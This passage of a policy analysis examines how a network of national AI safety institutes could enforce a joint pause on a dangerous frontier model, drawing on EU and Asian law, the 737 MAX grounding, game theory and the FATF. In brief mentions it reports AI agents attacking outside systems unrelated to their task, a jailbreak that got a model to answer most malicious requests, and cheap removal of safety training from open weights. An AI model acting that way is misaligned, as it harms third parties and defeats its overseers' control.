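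His argument is persuasive for a developer that uses the model in Paris or Dublin, but less so for our Californian company, which could keep the model on American servers and let only its American staff use it. Pistillo identifies another possible route. The Act also covers systems whose output is used in the EU, so the Commission could argue that a successor model on sale in Europe is the output of the model that designed it. That would be a bold argument to try for the first time in an emergency. Even Pistillo accepts that development before any internal use arguably falls outside the Act.

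If the company had no plans to sell the model in Europe at all, most of the legal arguments for reaching it would disappear.

### Britain, Japan and South Korea

The British institute couldn't insist on testing Mythos 5.1, and it can't stop a company from training a model either. The British government could pass a law to change this, and such a law would matter more than in most countries because Google DeepMind is based in London. But a bill would take months unless ministers had prepared it beforehand.

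Japan's 2025 AI law aims mainly to promote the technology. It allows the government to investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance, but it sets no fines for companies that ignore that guidance. The Japanese institute tests models and writes advice.

South Korea has more formal authority. Under its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, the science minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation, and the law also applies to foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users. The Korean institute does not have this power. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that size would hardly matter to a frontier developer, although the developer might well dislike being in open breach of Korean law.

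All three governments could ask their parliaments for the power to keep a named model off the market. A government that already had this power could respond to a declaration within days.

### Contracts, data centres and chips

No government needs a special AI law to stop buying from a company, although procurement rules and existing contracts may slow it down. All ten members could do this, including those with no frontier developer of their own. Stopping purchases can't halt training, but the company would lose prestige as well as money, and banks and hospitals might follow the government's example.

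The US government would have the most influence as a customer. AI companies have become central partners in American national security, according to Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026). If the US government opposed the declaration, an American developer that lost a Canadian government contract could hope to make up for the loss with US government contracts.

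A government that controls cloud computing can stop training directly, but only in data centres on its own territory. If our Californian company trained its model in a rented data centre in Canada, Canada would become a second host state and could order the data centre to stop the work, if Canadian law allowed it. The company could try to move the training run elsewhere, though finding tens of thousands of free chips at short notice would be difficult. If every data centre it used was in the United States, no other government could stop the training this way.

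A few other countries have some influence over American training runs because they supply AI chips or what is needed to make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced chips for AI. South Korean companies make much of the fast memory those chips need, Japanese companies supply essential materials and equipment, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. South Korea and Japan belong to the Network, but Taiwan does not. The Netherlands is represented only through the EU, whose AI Office has no authority over Dutch export licences.

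Refusing to export any of these would work slowly, since the developer already owns or rents the chips for its current training run. It would also harm chip customers who had nothing to do with the dangerous model, and the US government could retaliate against countries that rely on it for defence. Governments might threaten an export ban to support a long pause, but it would be a poor response to an emergency that needs action within a week.

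### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2019, governments grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, an American airliner, almost everywhere within four days, without a treaty body or a joint vote. A Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines one crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

China's aviation regulator was the first in the world to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, on 11 March, according to Reuters' *Boeing 737 MAX returns to China*. The EU and many other authorities then banned it too. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane in the United States, still saw no safety problem, and Boeing's chief executive defended the plane in a call with President Trump, as Fortune (2019) reported.

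Canada kept its airspace open to the 737 Max until 13 March. Its transport minister, Marc Garneau, had said that he wouldn't hesitate to fly on the plane, but he closed Canadian airspace to it after seeing new data, according to Travelweek's *Boeing and the worldwide grounding of the 737 Max*. The FAA, the plane's home regulator, issued its emergency order the same day, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). It was nearly the last regulator to act, and FlightGlobal's *Timeline of the twists and turns in the grounding* describes its decision as having "essentially completed" the worldwide grounding.

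The case offers encouragement for a joint declaration. Each regulator acted within its own territory, so none needed American permission, and every new ban made the FAA's position harder to defend. A declaration by several institutes could have a similar effect by giving many governments a reason to act in the same week. Later investigations also supported the early bans by identifying seven safety issues that had contributed to the crashes.

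But the comparison fails at the most important point, because a plane loses much of its use if it can't enter foreign airspace, whereas a developer can train a model without access to foreign markets. The bans didn't stop Boeing from building the 737 MAX. It continued for about ten months after the grounding, parking the planes it couldn't deliver, until mounting costs led it to suspend production in January 2020. With AI, the danger may arise during training, and a model can become more capable while its developer waits for permission to enter a market.

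The evidence was also very different. Two planes of the same type had crashed, killing 346 people. The Network would want governments to act on test results before anyone had been hurt, and many ministers would find that much easier to put off.

Governments coordinated the 737 MAX's return no better than its grounding. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, but Boeing delivered no new planes of this model to Chinese airlines for more than four years after the crash. If governments imposed their own AI bans without agreeing on how to end them, a developer that had fixed the danger could wait years for one government to lift its ban, and would have less reason to cooperate the next time.

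### When Washington does not act

Suppose the model in California is halfway through a four-month training run, and an earlier version could already design its own successor. The institutes of Britain, Canada, France, Japan and the EU declare that the conditions for a pause are met. CAISI does not sign, and the White House announces it will take no action. This US response is plausible, since Leicht judged in September 2026 that Trump was not interested in government support for slower development and that Congress was unlikely to act in time.

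On the first day, Canada and Britain could stop signing new contracts with the company. Within a week, if the Commission found an apparent breach, it could order interim measures to keep the new model off the EU market. Training would continue, though, and the company could truthfully reply that it had no plans to release the model for months.

In the second week, the AI Office could demand access to the model. If the company intended to sell the model in Europe, the Commission could use the company's own notice of the training run to argue that the company's duties had already begun. The company would probably cite Article 2(8) and refuse. Even if the Commission sent its preliminary findings that same week, the company would have at least 21 days to answer, so a fine could hardly come before the fifth week. It would probably take much longer, and a court case could outlast the training run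 by years.

Meanwhile, the company's existing models would still be on sale in Europe. Forcing them off the market would put much more pressure on the company, but the Commission would need grounds for acting against those models. A court might well object if the Commission banned a safe product to stop work on a dangerous one.

California could do a little more than foreign governments. Its law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, as Pistillo notes. EU law may not cover that use. The state could seek a penalty if the company broke its obligations, but the law doesn't provide for an order to stop training. The federal government might also oppose the state in court. It intervened in the developer xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado AI law, according to Pillsbury.

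The company's American competitors might be willing to pause if it did. But an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can break antitrust law, and Leicht and Singer mention the argument that the president could use that law against them. Washington would then be actively obstructing companies that wanted to pause.

After two months, the most likely result is that the company has lost some contracts and faces a ban in Europe, while the model has finished training and begun work on its successor. Only a voluntary decision by the company or a change of mind in Washington would have prevented this. The FAA's reversal shows that Washington could change its mind, and the June letter suggests the Commerce Department could then act within a day.

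Foreign governments could improve their chances by promising, before any emergency, to refuse market access to any model whose training continued after a joint declaration, even if the company later made it safe. A developer would then have to weigh the value of continuing against the loss of future sales in all those countries. The EU would probably need to amend the AI Act, since its present powers depend on a breach of existing rules. Most other members would need new laws.

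The threat would work best against a model that the company wanted to sell. A company that wanted the model only to design a successor could keep it at home and sell the successor abroad. The ban would therefore have to cover any later model built with the help of the first, and regulators in Brussels or Tokyo would need to find out how a company in California had made its products.

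## Why a developer abroad might follow without being ordered

After a joint declaration, a developer could stop training even if no government ordered it to. Its managers might believe the warning, or fear losing customers, staff and investors if they ignored it. But they would also worry about falling behind, so their decision would depend heavily on what they expected their competitors to do.

### Two developers and a declaration

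Suppose a developer in California and another in Paris must each decide whether to stop training after a declaration. Neither knows what the other will do. The table gives each company's score for each outcome, counting both profit and safety, with the California company's score first.

| | Paris stops | Paris continues |
|---|---|---|
| California stops | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| California continues | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

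Both companies would rather stop together than continue together. But if Paris stops, California gets 5 by continuing and 4 by stopping. If Paris continues, California gets 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. Continuing is better by 1 in both cases, and Paris faces the same choice, so both continue and get 1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

A declaration that only made the companies trust each other more would fail here. If q is the probability that Paris stops, California can expect these scores:

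- from stopping: 4q
- from continuing: 5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 4q + 1

The difference is 1 whatever the value of q. Even if California were certain that Paris would stop, it would do better by continuing.

A penalty can change that. If a company expects to lose more than 1 point by continuing, stopping becomes its best choice whatever its rival does. If it sees only a one-in-four chance that governments and customers will punish it, the punishment must be more than 4 points for the expected loss to exceed 1.

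Suppose the institutes' tests convince both companies that the danger is real. Continuing alone becomes less attractive, because the company that continues may lose control of its model. If the value of continuing alone falls from 5 to 3, California can expect 3q + 1 × (1 − q) = 2q + 1 from continuing and still 4q from stopping. Stopping is better when 4q is greater than 2q + 1, which means when Paris is more than 50 per cent likely to stop. At 60 per cent, stopping is worth 2.4 and continuing 2.2, while at 40 per cent, stopping is worth 1.6 and continuing 1.8.

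In this situation a declaration could work without any penalty. It would have to be public, because each company needs to know that the other has heard the same warning and is weighing the same choice. A small penalty would still help. If it lowered the expected payoff from continuing by half a point, the California company would stop as long as it thought there was a more than 25 per cent chance that the Paris company would stop.

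More competitors make this harder. If there were nine developers and a single holdout could spoil the pause, each company would need to believe that all eight others would probably stop. If the eight decided independently, each would have to be about 92 per cent likely to stop (0.92^8 ≈ 0.51). In practice they would influence one another, which could raise or lower the chance that all eight stop. Amodei has the same worry about safety in general. He thinks one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk, as Stanton reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

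Developers also meet again, unlike the players of a single game. Suppose that the two companies decide afresh every month, with continuing alone worth 5 again, and that each will stop only as long as the other has always stopped. A company that breaks the pause gets 5 once and then 1 a month, instead of 4 a month. If it values each month at a fraction d of the month before, it does better to keep the pause when

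4 / (1 − d) ≥ 5 + d / (1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/4. Nearly every company values next month at more than a quarter of this one, so this is a strong argument that voluntary pauses can last. It fails if a company can cheat unnoticed, or if a month's head start is enough to win the race for good. A model that designs its own successor might provide such a head start.

### Experiments with a danger threshold

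Experiments on climate cooperation give some idea of how people behave when they face a shared catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at a German university into groups of ten and gave each student €31. Each student could spend up to €11 on poker chips for the group, with the first ten chips costing €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip earned each of the ten members €0.05, but if the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15.

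Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, which were not binding. The students then bought their chips without seeing what the others were buying. Each of the four versions of the game had ten groups:

| Chips needed | Loss if the group failed | Groups that were sure to avoid the loss | Average chips bought per group | Students who kept their pledge |
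|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 | 98% |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 18% |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 | 25% |

Where the table gives a range, a spinning wheel picked the number after the students had bought their chips. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold destroyed cooperation. Of the twenty groups that faced an uncertain threshold, sixteen were certain to suffer the loss. The other four had at best a 20 per cent chance of escaping it, and none did.

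The price of a chip explains most of this. When the threshold was known to be 150, a student who bought fifteen chips paid €6 and finished with €32.50 if everyone else did the same. If nobody bought any, each student finished with €16. Nobody wanted to leave the group short. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, an extra €1 chip reduced the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The lower risk was worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the chip returned the usual €0.05, so the buyer lost €0.80 on it.

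The students' pledges are a reason to be wary of relying on company promises. Students who didn't know the threshold pledged slightly more chips than those who did (15.8 each, against 14.7), but then bought fewer than eight each. They used their pledges to encourage others to buy chips.

In a later paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), the same researchers looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. Their theory put it at a range of 15.8 chips, because in any wider range an extra €1 chip was worth less than €1 to the person who bought it. The results for 500 students fit this well. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of ten groups were sure to avoid the loss and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance. When it lay between 140 and 160, every group failed. The share of students who kept their pledges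 fell from 80 to 55 per cent between these two versions. (The figures for the fixed threshold and for the widest range match those of 2012, so the two papers probably share those groups.)

### From poker chips to a pause

Nobody knows how capable a model can become before it is catastrophically dangerous. The students could tolerate uncertainty of about a tenth of the threshold, and the uncertainty about AI is surely wider. On this evidence, a general fear of powerful AI will not make developers stop, even if they all share it and promise to act on it.

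If the Network's members agreed on a fixed alarm level, developers would at least know where the line was. But the students' threshold was built into the game, and a group that missed it automatically suffered the loss. Officials would choose the alarm level, and a developer could cross it without anything terrible happening. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted a scientific threshold because a political one would not be credible. Developers might likewise ignore an alarm level if they saw no danger in crossing it.

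The level would deter developers more if they knew they would be penalized for crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this approach for climate treaties, citing the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade with countries outside it. If the loss of trade is greater than the gain from staying out, every country wants to join as long as the others do. A promise, made before any emergency, to refuse market access to developers who cross the level could create a similar incentive for AI. Everybody would know the level at which the penalty applied, even if the exact point at which AI became dangerous remained uncertain.

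In the experiments, the students cooperated just as well when they didn't know whether they stood to lose €10 or €20. The institutes may therefore be able to concentrate on defining the test result that triggers a pause, without first agreeing on how many people a dangerous model could harm.

An imperfect warning is probably better than none. Earlier research cited in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* found that groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. Better measurement can also help, though Barrett and Dannenberg caution that early warnings may come late or be wrong, and may not reduce the uncertainty enough to change behaviour.

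These results carry over to AI developers only roughly, and the direction of the effect seems more trustworthy than its size. The students played for about €30, made one real decision and were all in the same position. Among developers, the company in the lead gives up the most by stopping, while a company a few months behind may welcome a pause. Crossing the threshold never benefited a student, whereas a developer may hope to own the most powerful technology in the world if the warning proves false. However, developers can talk for months and watch each other's behaviour, while the students could only exchange two numbers.

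### Promises to stop

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level.

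Companies from several countries made this promise to stop, but each company sets the level at which it would stop and decides whether its model has reached that level. The signatories agreed to consider outside evaluations, including their home governments', as appropriate, so an institute's finding is evidence for the company to weigh. The promise also covers only a company's own models, so Mistral would not have to stop anything if the institutes found that a Californian company's model was dangerous.

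Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, had proposed a way to fill that gap in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
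4. The developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safety measures in place.
5. They resume work only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, hire the same auditor and all pause if any model failed the auditor's tests, or pause because the law required it. The version with a shared auditor comes closest to a joint trigger, and the Network's institutes could in principle act together as that auditor.

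Competition law is a serious obstacle even when companies' motives are good, as Alaga and Schuett recognise. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that it had to forbid its members to compete on price because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case differs from an AI pause because the carmakers held back a technology that protected people, but it shows that companies can break EU law by limiting technical development. EU law does exempt some agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition. A short pause after a well-supported warning might qualify, but few companies would want to test that in court.

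A developer could reduce the legal risk by promising independently to stop whenever a named group of institutes issues a declaration. It would then be responding to a public event rather than to a deal with its rivals. But no company wants to stop alone, so each would be tempted to add "if the others do too". If several companies published matching promises with that condition, a prosecutor might well call the result an agreement. A government request or a legal exemption would be safer.

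Anthropic's experience suggests that an unconditional promise to pause may not last when competitors keep going. Its original 2023 policy required it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. He was describing the situation of a developer that stops alone, which gets the lowest score, 0, in the game above. His reasoning is understandable, but it means that the company's pledge was weakest when competition was most intense, which is when a pause might matter most.

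### The calls to slow down

The largest developers then publicly supported slowing down together. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September 2026, and within nine hours Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

Amodei had two main reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems unrelated to its task. He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argued, an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is also a good argument for a pause, if researchers know how they would use the time.

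But Amodei was calling for pacing, not a pause. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democracies coordinate limits on the rate of progress and then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He expected some of the coordination between companies to need government support because of legal difficulties. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI could address safety without new legislation or an antitrust exemption. The two positions are compatible, since a company can admit evaluators without raising antitrust questions but cannot so easily agree with its rivals on a release date for the next model.

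OpenAI came closest to asking for an international trigger. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company would support compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). He did not name a body that would decide. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown altogether. In the game above, one such refusal is enough to make the other companies doubt that stopping would benefit them.

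David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls for a slowdown were just an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour. The taunt was effective because a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown might refuse to go first, just as a company that wanted only the credit would.

The White House responded with the Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems. A worrying result therefore ends up with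 the company's own directors. The Accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and Amodei called it only a start.

In November, Amodei went further and outlined a law. He wants government agencies, or testers they license, to examine every frontier model. By following a well-defined procedure, the government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He also proposes a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on a trial basis. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

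The delay is a better answer to Sacks than another essay, because Anthropic gave something up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A joint declaration would therefore require a lot of a company, which could lose its whole lead in a three-month pause if its competitors carried on.

None of these promises or proposals makes a finding by the Network a trigger:

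| Promise or proposal | Who judges the danger | What should follow | Would an institute's finding trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | Evaluators, perhaps one shared auditor | The developer and its rivals pause | Only if an institute acted as the evaluator |
| Anthropic's original policy, 2023 to 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic pauses training | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company | The company does not develop or release its own model | No |
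| Company heads' calls, September 2026 | Nobody named | Slower development | No |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The company's own teams and an outside auditor | The board has the problem fixed | No |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | Government agencies or licensed testers | The government may block training or release | Possibly, for a national institute |

Amodei's proposal would do the most to strengthen a joint declaration. If Congress passed such a law and made CAISI the testing agency, the American institute's signature on a declaration could start the process of blocking a model, though the British or Japanese institute's signature would not.

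### Whether a pause is possible or wise

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

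The claim that a pause is infeasible is partly self-fulfilling. When two companies both see a danger, each will stop only if it thinks the other probably will. Every time the head of a leading developer calls a pause impossible, his competitors have more reason to expect him to continue. But he may be right that his competitors wouldn't stop, and a company that promised to stop in the hope that Meta would follow would be taking a large risk.

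His objections apply more strongly to halting all frontier development for years than to a limited pause after a specific finding. He wants the government to be able to block the training of a single dangerous model, so he accepts that an outside body should sometimes make a developer stop. He and the supporters of a joint trigger differ mainly over which body should decide and whether companies with no dangerous model should also have to stop.

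Amodei's critics doubt that companies should lead this effort. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Anthropic did revise the safety promise in its 2023 pause policy when keeping it became a disadvantage in the race, which supports Karpf's argument. The six-week delay counts somewhat against it, although Anthropic chose the delay's length and could end it at any time.

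In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks that by racing to build superintelligence the company encourages others to race. If he is right, developers can't be relied on to judge when to stop, even when they are sincere, which strengthens the case for letting outside institutes decide.

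### A list that banks obey

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how a network without legal force can still change behaviour abroad. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now has about 40 members. It has no founding treaty, and its recommendations are not legally binding. Like the Network, it works by consensus and writes shared standards.

The FATF enforces its standards through publicity. Experts from several countries examine another country's laws and check whether they work in practice. If they find serious weaknesses, the country usually gets about a year to improve. After that, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" and agree an action plan with its government. The worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, go on a "black list."

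Most of the pressure then comes from banks. National laws require them to check business with blacklisted countries more closely, and regulators can punish them severely for careless checks. HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion in 2012 after American authorities found that it had failed to stop drug money and had broken sanctions. The FATF does not ask banks to apply the same extra checks to grey-listed countries, but many banks still become more cautious because checks are expensive and mistakes can cost even more.

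In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. That is a large effect for a list with no legal force. However, countries with weak controls on money laundering often have other problems that discourage investors, and no statistical method can perfectly separate the effects of those problems from the effect of the listing.

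Other studies found smaller effects. In 2016, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used records from SWIFT, the international payment-messaging network, and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. Olga Balakina and colleagues found no general effect of FATF blacklisting on international bank flows. The size of the penalty is uncertain, but governments want to avoid it. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listing made countries quicker to pass laws against financing terrorism, which she attributed to market pressure. Pakistan spent 2018 to 2022 completing 34 tasks to leave the grey list.

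Four years would be far too long for an AI emergency, and even a new listing by the FATF follows more than a year of assessment and warning. The Network would need to prepare its standards and the consequences beforehand, so that it could list a developer within days of a declaration.

The FATF has also been much harder on weak countries than on powerful ones. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest rating for knowing who really owns American companies, but the FATF never put the country on a list. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist Russia, though Ukraine asked it to. A Network that depended on consensus would probably find it just as hard to list an American developer.

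### Who would play the banks' part

For a similar list to work on AI developers, someone would have to control something the developers need and have their own reason to withhold it. Cloud and chip companies control the computing power, but Google and Microsoft train frontier models themselves, so cutting off a rival would look like an attempt to harm it. Nvidia would lose sales by refusing a customer and would gain little unless a government stepped in.

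Safety concerns have not easily deterred investors so far. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu notes, and it still went public in November. Altman delayed OpenAI's share offering on safety grounds, but the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. A joint finding about a named model could have more effect than a general warning, because shareholders who lost money after an accident could use it in court against directors who ignored it.

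Insurers and business customers would have similar reasons to pay attention. An insurer could refuse to cover a hospital that used a listed developer's models, and the hospital would then have trouble explaining to its patients why it still used them. If businesses provided 60 per cent of the hypothetical developer's $60 billion turnover and a quarter of them left, it would lose $9 billion a year (0.6 × 0.25 × 60), as much as if it lost the whole EU market. But those customers would have to leave the company altogether, because a dangerous model that hasn't been released has no customers to lose.

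The developers' own employees can interfere with training directly. Skilled researchers are scarce, and 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which shows that many care about the issue. Amodei describes a milder form of this pressure. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates praise the practice to get the job. Executives can also overrule their employees. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began to hack outside systems. A declaration by several national institutes would at least make such warnings harder to dismiss.

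None of these groups is yet in the banks' position, because nobody requires them to respond to a list. Karpf similarly argues that supervisors who work inside banks are effective only because the government puts them there. The FATF's lists also depend on laws, but those laws apply to the banks and not to the listed country. That is the most useful part of the precedent for the Network's members. Japan, for example, could require Japanese banks, insurers and investors to justify any new business with a listed developer in San Francisco. Those investors include SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers.

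## Developers in China, outside the network

The pressures described so far work on companies that need customers, investors or data centres in the Network's member countries. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, needs few of these, and China has no institute in the Network. Yet Chinese developers make the best open-weight models and are only months behind the leading American companies.

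The British institute recently found that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. In January 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into a single score and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

Both estimates cover only released models, and the gap between the best unreleased models may be wider. Four to seven months is a reasonable working figure, but nobody outside the companies can be sure of it.

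### Weights that nobody can recall

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 700 gigabytes. Downloading it at one gigabit per second takes about an hour and a half (700 ÷ 0.125 = 5,600 seconds). The user can then run the model without contacting DeepSeek again.

In June 2026 Anthropic could cut off every customer's access to its Mythos and Fable models within a day, because customers used them through servers it controlled. DeepSeek could delete its model file and withdraw the licence, but copies held by others would keep working, and one surviving copy would be enough for people to spread the model again.

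A downloaded model's safeguards are in the same file as the model, so users can train them away. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid most of the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200, using a single graphics chip. Users can also train a downloaded model on a narrow task or connect it to better tools, so it may become more dangerous during a pause even if its developer does nothing.

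The same is true of open-weight models from Meta and Mistral, but the Network has members in Washington and Paris who could raise the alarm before those models are released. The ten institutes would normally start testing a model from Hangzhou on the day everyone else could download it. If they needed two weeks to agree on a finding, it would come too late to prevent the spread, though banks and hospitals could still use it to learn which attacks to prepare for.

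Member states could make the copies harder to use by forbidding their cloud companies to host a named model. The largest models need a server with several expensive chips, which most people would have to rent. The ban would therefore stop many casual users, but not a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group.

### How a declaration could reach Hangzhou

In early 2025 several governments restricted DeepSeek's chatbot, mostly over privacy and security. Italy's data protection authority blocked it, Australia banned it from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads from February to April. DeepSeek released an improved V3 model in March, during the suspension, and people in all three countries could still download the weights. The episode suggests that losing foreign users would do little to a company that gives its best models away, though it is not a fair test of a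 pause because these governments were not trying to stop DeepSeek from training. Alibaba has more to lose because it sells cloud computing abroad.

Chip supply looks like a stronger source of leverage, but the United States already restricts exports of its most advanced chips to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports new curbs around the time of the two presidents' November meeting. A threat to withhold chips works only if a company that stops training can expect to get them. American officials justify the controls by the need to stay ahead of China, so a Chinese developer has little reason to expect that a three-month pause would ease them.

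Evidence might influence developers in China more than threats would. If the institutes found a danger in an open-weight model, they could publish the test, and Chinese researchers could download the model and repeat the test. They have the skills to do so. According to IAPS, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institution, has built a safety benchmark that tests whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. CAICT, a think tank inside China's industry ministry, evaluates models on a platform called Fangsheng.

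This route is mostly unavailable for a closed American model. Chinese testers can't examine an unreleased model in California, and the institutes could not safely publish the details of a weapons test, so Beijing would have to take the word of the US government and its allies. But Chinese developers would probably reach the same level some months later and could then look for the danger themselves. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September call for pacing as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer attribute this mainly to geopolitics, including fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. They think Beijing may change its position when Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

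Who publishes the evidence also matters. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The finding was useful and anyone could check it, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Officials in Beijing were unlikely to read that as a neutral safety warning. A CAISI finding against an American company would be far more persuasive to them, because CAISI would have had strong reasons to avoid making it.

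### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk directly about AI. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

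Presidents Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their Washington summit a few days later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* notes that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government did not use it. If American officials read "SI" as the most powerful systems and Chinese officials read "AI" as any system, they would disagree about what to report, though the difference in wording may only reflect Trump's dislike of the older term.

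Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* reports that the two sides would share best practices for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in command of the technology, and alert each other to serious incidents. He did not commit to limiting the speed of AI development.

The hotline is therefore for a government to tell the other about a serious incident with a model from its own country. That is narrower than what a joint declaration would need:

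| | Incident channel, as announced | Joint declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The US or Chinese government | The institutes of up to ten members |
| Subject | A serious incident involving the sender's own models | A dangerous model, from any country |
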